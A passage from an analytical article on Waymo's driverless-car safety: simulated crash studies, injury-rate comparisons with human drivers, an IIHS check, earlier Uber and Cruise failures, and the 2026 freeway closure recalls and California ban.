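Eleven of the junction crashes involved a driver who ran a red light, and the system avoided all of them. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one that closely resembles the red-light example. A speeding car approaches a red light from the side while the simulated Waymo car has a green. The Waymo car predicts that the other driver won't stop, and slows down until the speeding car has passed. This is encouraging, but a system that failed in 24% of such crashes would have a 5% chance of avoiding all 11.

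In all four crashes that became less severe, a driver turned left across the Waymo car's path. The system braked or steered too late to avoid the crashes, but it cut the impact speeds from 39–51 mph to 13–35 mph. Unlike a red-light runner, a turning driver may give no warning until the turn begins. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In one of these, the Waymo car was stopped at a red light and could do little to avoid or lessen the impact.

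The system avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, which Scanlon and colleagues define as braking harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or turning sharply. In the red-light example, braking at 6 m/s² would be urgent, but slowing early at 1 or 2 m/s² would not.

These results can't show that the system responds better than people in general, because the researchers selected only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid. Suppose human drivers avoid 999 of every 1,000 red-light runners. A system that avoided the one they hit, but hit two of the other 999, would get a perfect score in this test and still crash twice as often as people.

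Waymo also compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It used the Chandler crashes again, excluding those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. The model approached each conflict just as Waymo's system did, so the test compared only their emergency responses. In results published in 2022, Waymo's system avoided 12 of 16 crashes and the model avoided 10.

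The difference between 12 crashes and 10 is too small to support a strong conclusion. An attentive person would apparently have avoided most of these crashes too, so much of the system's advantage over the original drivers may come from never being drunk or distracted. Both studies also tested software that is now at least four years old.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars have since driven far enough to compare their injury crashes directly with those of human drivers. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places. By that estimate, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody.

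The human figure comes from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raise the human rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. They could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

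Waymo did this analysis itself and has a stake in the result. But it used crash reports that NHTSA requires, and it published the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers.

There is still too little data to compare fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance.

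Waymo doesn't say who was at fault in its crashes, so the 82% figure combines two benefits. Its cars cause fewer crashes, and they may also avoid more of the crashes that other people would cause. The types of crash help to separate these benefits.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
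| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's method counts crashed vehicles, so a junction crash between two human drivers adds two to the human total of 404. Usually one driver started the crash and the other had to respond, so about half of that total, or 202, would be responding drivers. If Waymo's cars never started a junction crash but responded no better than people, they would have had about 202 junction crashes. They had 15, which is 93% fewer even if other drivers started all of them, or 89% fewer without the correction for unreported crashes.

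This estimate is rough, because both drivers are careless in some crashes and Waymo's cars may meet fewer rule-breakers per mile than other cars do. But the gap is so large that obeying the rules can hardly explain all of it, so Waymo's cars must also be avoiding many of the people who break them.

They have no such advantage when another vehicle hits them from behind. Half of the 169 expected crashes is about 85, and Waymo had 88 crashes in this category. If the Waymo car was hit from behind in most of these, this happened to it about as often as it would to a human driver. In the three unchanged simulations from Chandler, the car was also hit from behind.

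### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has examined earlier data without relying on Waymo's crash comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this because the main difficulty in such comparisons is that companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often report nothing.

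By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had over the same distance. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

Teoh and colleagues also judged who had contributed most to each of the 64 crashes. They decided that it was the Waymo car in five crashes, may have been in another five, and was not in the remaining 54. These judgements are uncertain because companies wrote the crash descriptions and redacted parts of nearly all of them. The other driver can also contribute most to a crash without breaking a rule.

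Assigning blame can also leave open the most useful question, whether the car should have driven differently. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Even if the child stepped out unexpectedly, investigators would have to ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

Their figures for side-on and angled crashes are less favourable than Waymo's figures for junctions. Waymo's cars had 23 side-on and angled crashes, while human drivers would have had about 59, responding to another driver in about half of them, or 30. If other drivers started all 23 of Waymo's crashes, its cars had only about a fifth fewer than those 30. With so few crashes, that difference may be due to chance.

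Both sets of figures could be right, since Waymo's 15 junction crashes include only those with an injury and the 23 include crashes that damaged only property. When Waymo's cars can't avoid a crash, they may often slow down enough to make it less harmful, as they did in the four left-turn simulations. The newer figures also cover five times the distance and more recent software.

Empty cars explain only part of the low injury rate. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so there were fewer people to hurt. But Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, and Waymo says its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

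### Earlier failures and other operators

In February 2016, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, moved sideways to get around sandbags in its lane and hit a bus coming up from behind. Its software had predicted that the bus would let it in. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) attributes the collision to an incorrect assumption about how others would behave. The bus driver did not have to break a rule for that assumption to be wrong, so a predictor can fail by assuming that drivers will be courteous as well as by assuming that they will obey the rules.

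In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. US investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The human supervisor in the car was not watching the road. The pedestrian was visible for several seconds, longer than a driver running a red light at speed would be, so the software had time to respond, but it kept changing its classification of her.

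In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. Pulling over is a common fallback manoeuvre, but it was dangerous here because the system did not recognise that she was underneath the car. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down self-driving programmes.

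Official crash reports give only a limited picture of how other operators compare with Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes in Cruise's driverless service that a person would or might have reported to the police. The Cruise car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in nine of them (22%), compared with 16% for Waymo. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had ten reportable crashes, including those with a human supervisor.

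These numbers can't show whose cars were safest. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. The share of crashes that each company's own cars caused is also misleading. If other drivers rarely hit a company's cars, the few crashes those cars cause will make up a large share of its total.

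### Closed freeways in 2026

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might drive into closed work zones on freeways. A robotaxi recall often means a software change or a limit on where the cars can drive, so they can stay in service. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. Dent (2026) notes in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that the cars could enter these zones at speed.

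Waymo restricted its freeway driving and took corrective action, but the failures happened again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents at closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

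The following day, another Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock. In a rolling roadblock, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for example so that police can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked its way.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. Hogan was confused but slowed down and stayed behind the police car, guessing what the officer wanted without needing to know the name of the manoeuvre. A planner that considers only lanes, speeds and obstacles could treat the same police car as slow traffic to overtake.

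California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department's spokesperson called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people were present. The roadblock incident also contributed to the decision. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing and will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

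Within a week, Waymo stopped its freeway trips in the rest of the country too. Until then, its cars had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Safety problems had forced Waymo to stop freeway rides in California twice that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

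### Two recalls, one fix

Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned a fault involving closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall concerned police hand signals. A car might stop when an officer signalled, but then enter the junction without permission. Waymo already had a fix. The recall covered cars with software older than an update of 17 September, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recall notice.

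The car therefore had to remember the gesture as well as recognise it. A traffic light shows red for as long as cars must stop, but an officer may hold up a hand for a second and then turn to face another lane. The car must keep obeying the order until the officer waves it on, even if a van blocks its view or the light turns green. Under most traffic laws the officer's signal overrides the light, but a planner can apply that rule only if it still has a record of the signal.

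| Failure in 2026 | Who had changed the usual rule | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps and work zones, April and May | Road crews | Restrictions and corrective action, but the failures returned |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | Road crews | No fix by 30 November; cars kept off freeways |
| Rolling roadblock, November | Police | Cars kept off freeways |
| Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | Police officers | Software update on 17 September, before the recall |

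None of these failures required another driver to break a rule. In most of them, the Waymo car broke the rules by driving where a closure or a police order forbade it to go. Better forecasts of red-light running would not have helped, just as they would not help in the first section's example of an officer directing traffic.

Handling lane closures is also difficult to learn from recorded traffic. A closure can consist of cones, a sign, a parked truck or some combination of these, and its layout may change overnight. If a policy relies on a stored map, the map will still show the lane as open. Recordings contain few examples of how to get out of a closure, because human drivers seldom enter one.

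### Why a good average can hide repeated failures

Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with its failures at closed freeway lanes, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Waymo had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%. If the comparison had included the 11 incidents in October and November, and all of them had injured somebody, the total would have risen to 193 and the reduction would have fallen to 81%.

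Waymo argues that its cars regularly meet difficult situations, such as another vehicle running a red light, and that their crash rates would not be so low if they handled these badly. This is a good argument in the case of red-light running. If Waymo's cars spent ten seconds of every mile at a junction with the roadside violation rate that Hu cites, they would have been present at about 2.4 million violations. Nearly all of these would have been harmless, but a system that ignored the dangerous ones would soon have had many serious crashes.

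The argument is much weaker for closed lanes, because cars meet them less often and a car may drive through one without hitting anybody. A system could make this mistake for months with no effect on its injury rate, until workers happened to be in the lane.

Crashes per mile do not measure the risk to those workers. For them, the important figure is how often a car that reaches a closed lane drives into it. If Waymo's cars entered 11 closed lanes during those weeks, their failure rate was 1.1% if they reached 1,000 such lanes and 0.011% if they reached 100,000. The number of failures alone can't show which figure is closer to the true rate, or whether human drivers do better.

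Shared software also makes failures cluster. A person who misreads a sign usually endangers one place on one occasion, but thousands of cars running the same software may all misread the same closure, and work crews can face several intrusions in one night. But shared software also lets a successful correction reach every car almost at once, as the update for hand signals did.

But proving that a rare failure has been fixed takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure. It can't collect these on freeways while its cars are kept off them, whether by a ban or by its own decision. It could test with human supervisors where regulators allow that, or simulate closures, but the simulations would have to include the layouts that its software has not yet learned to recognise.
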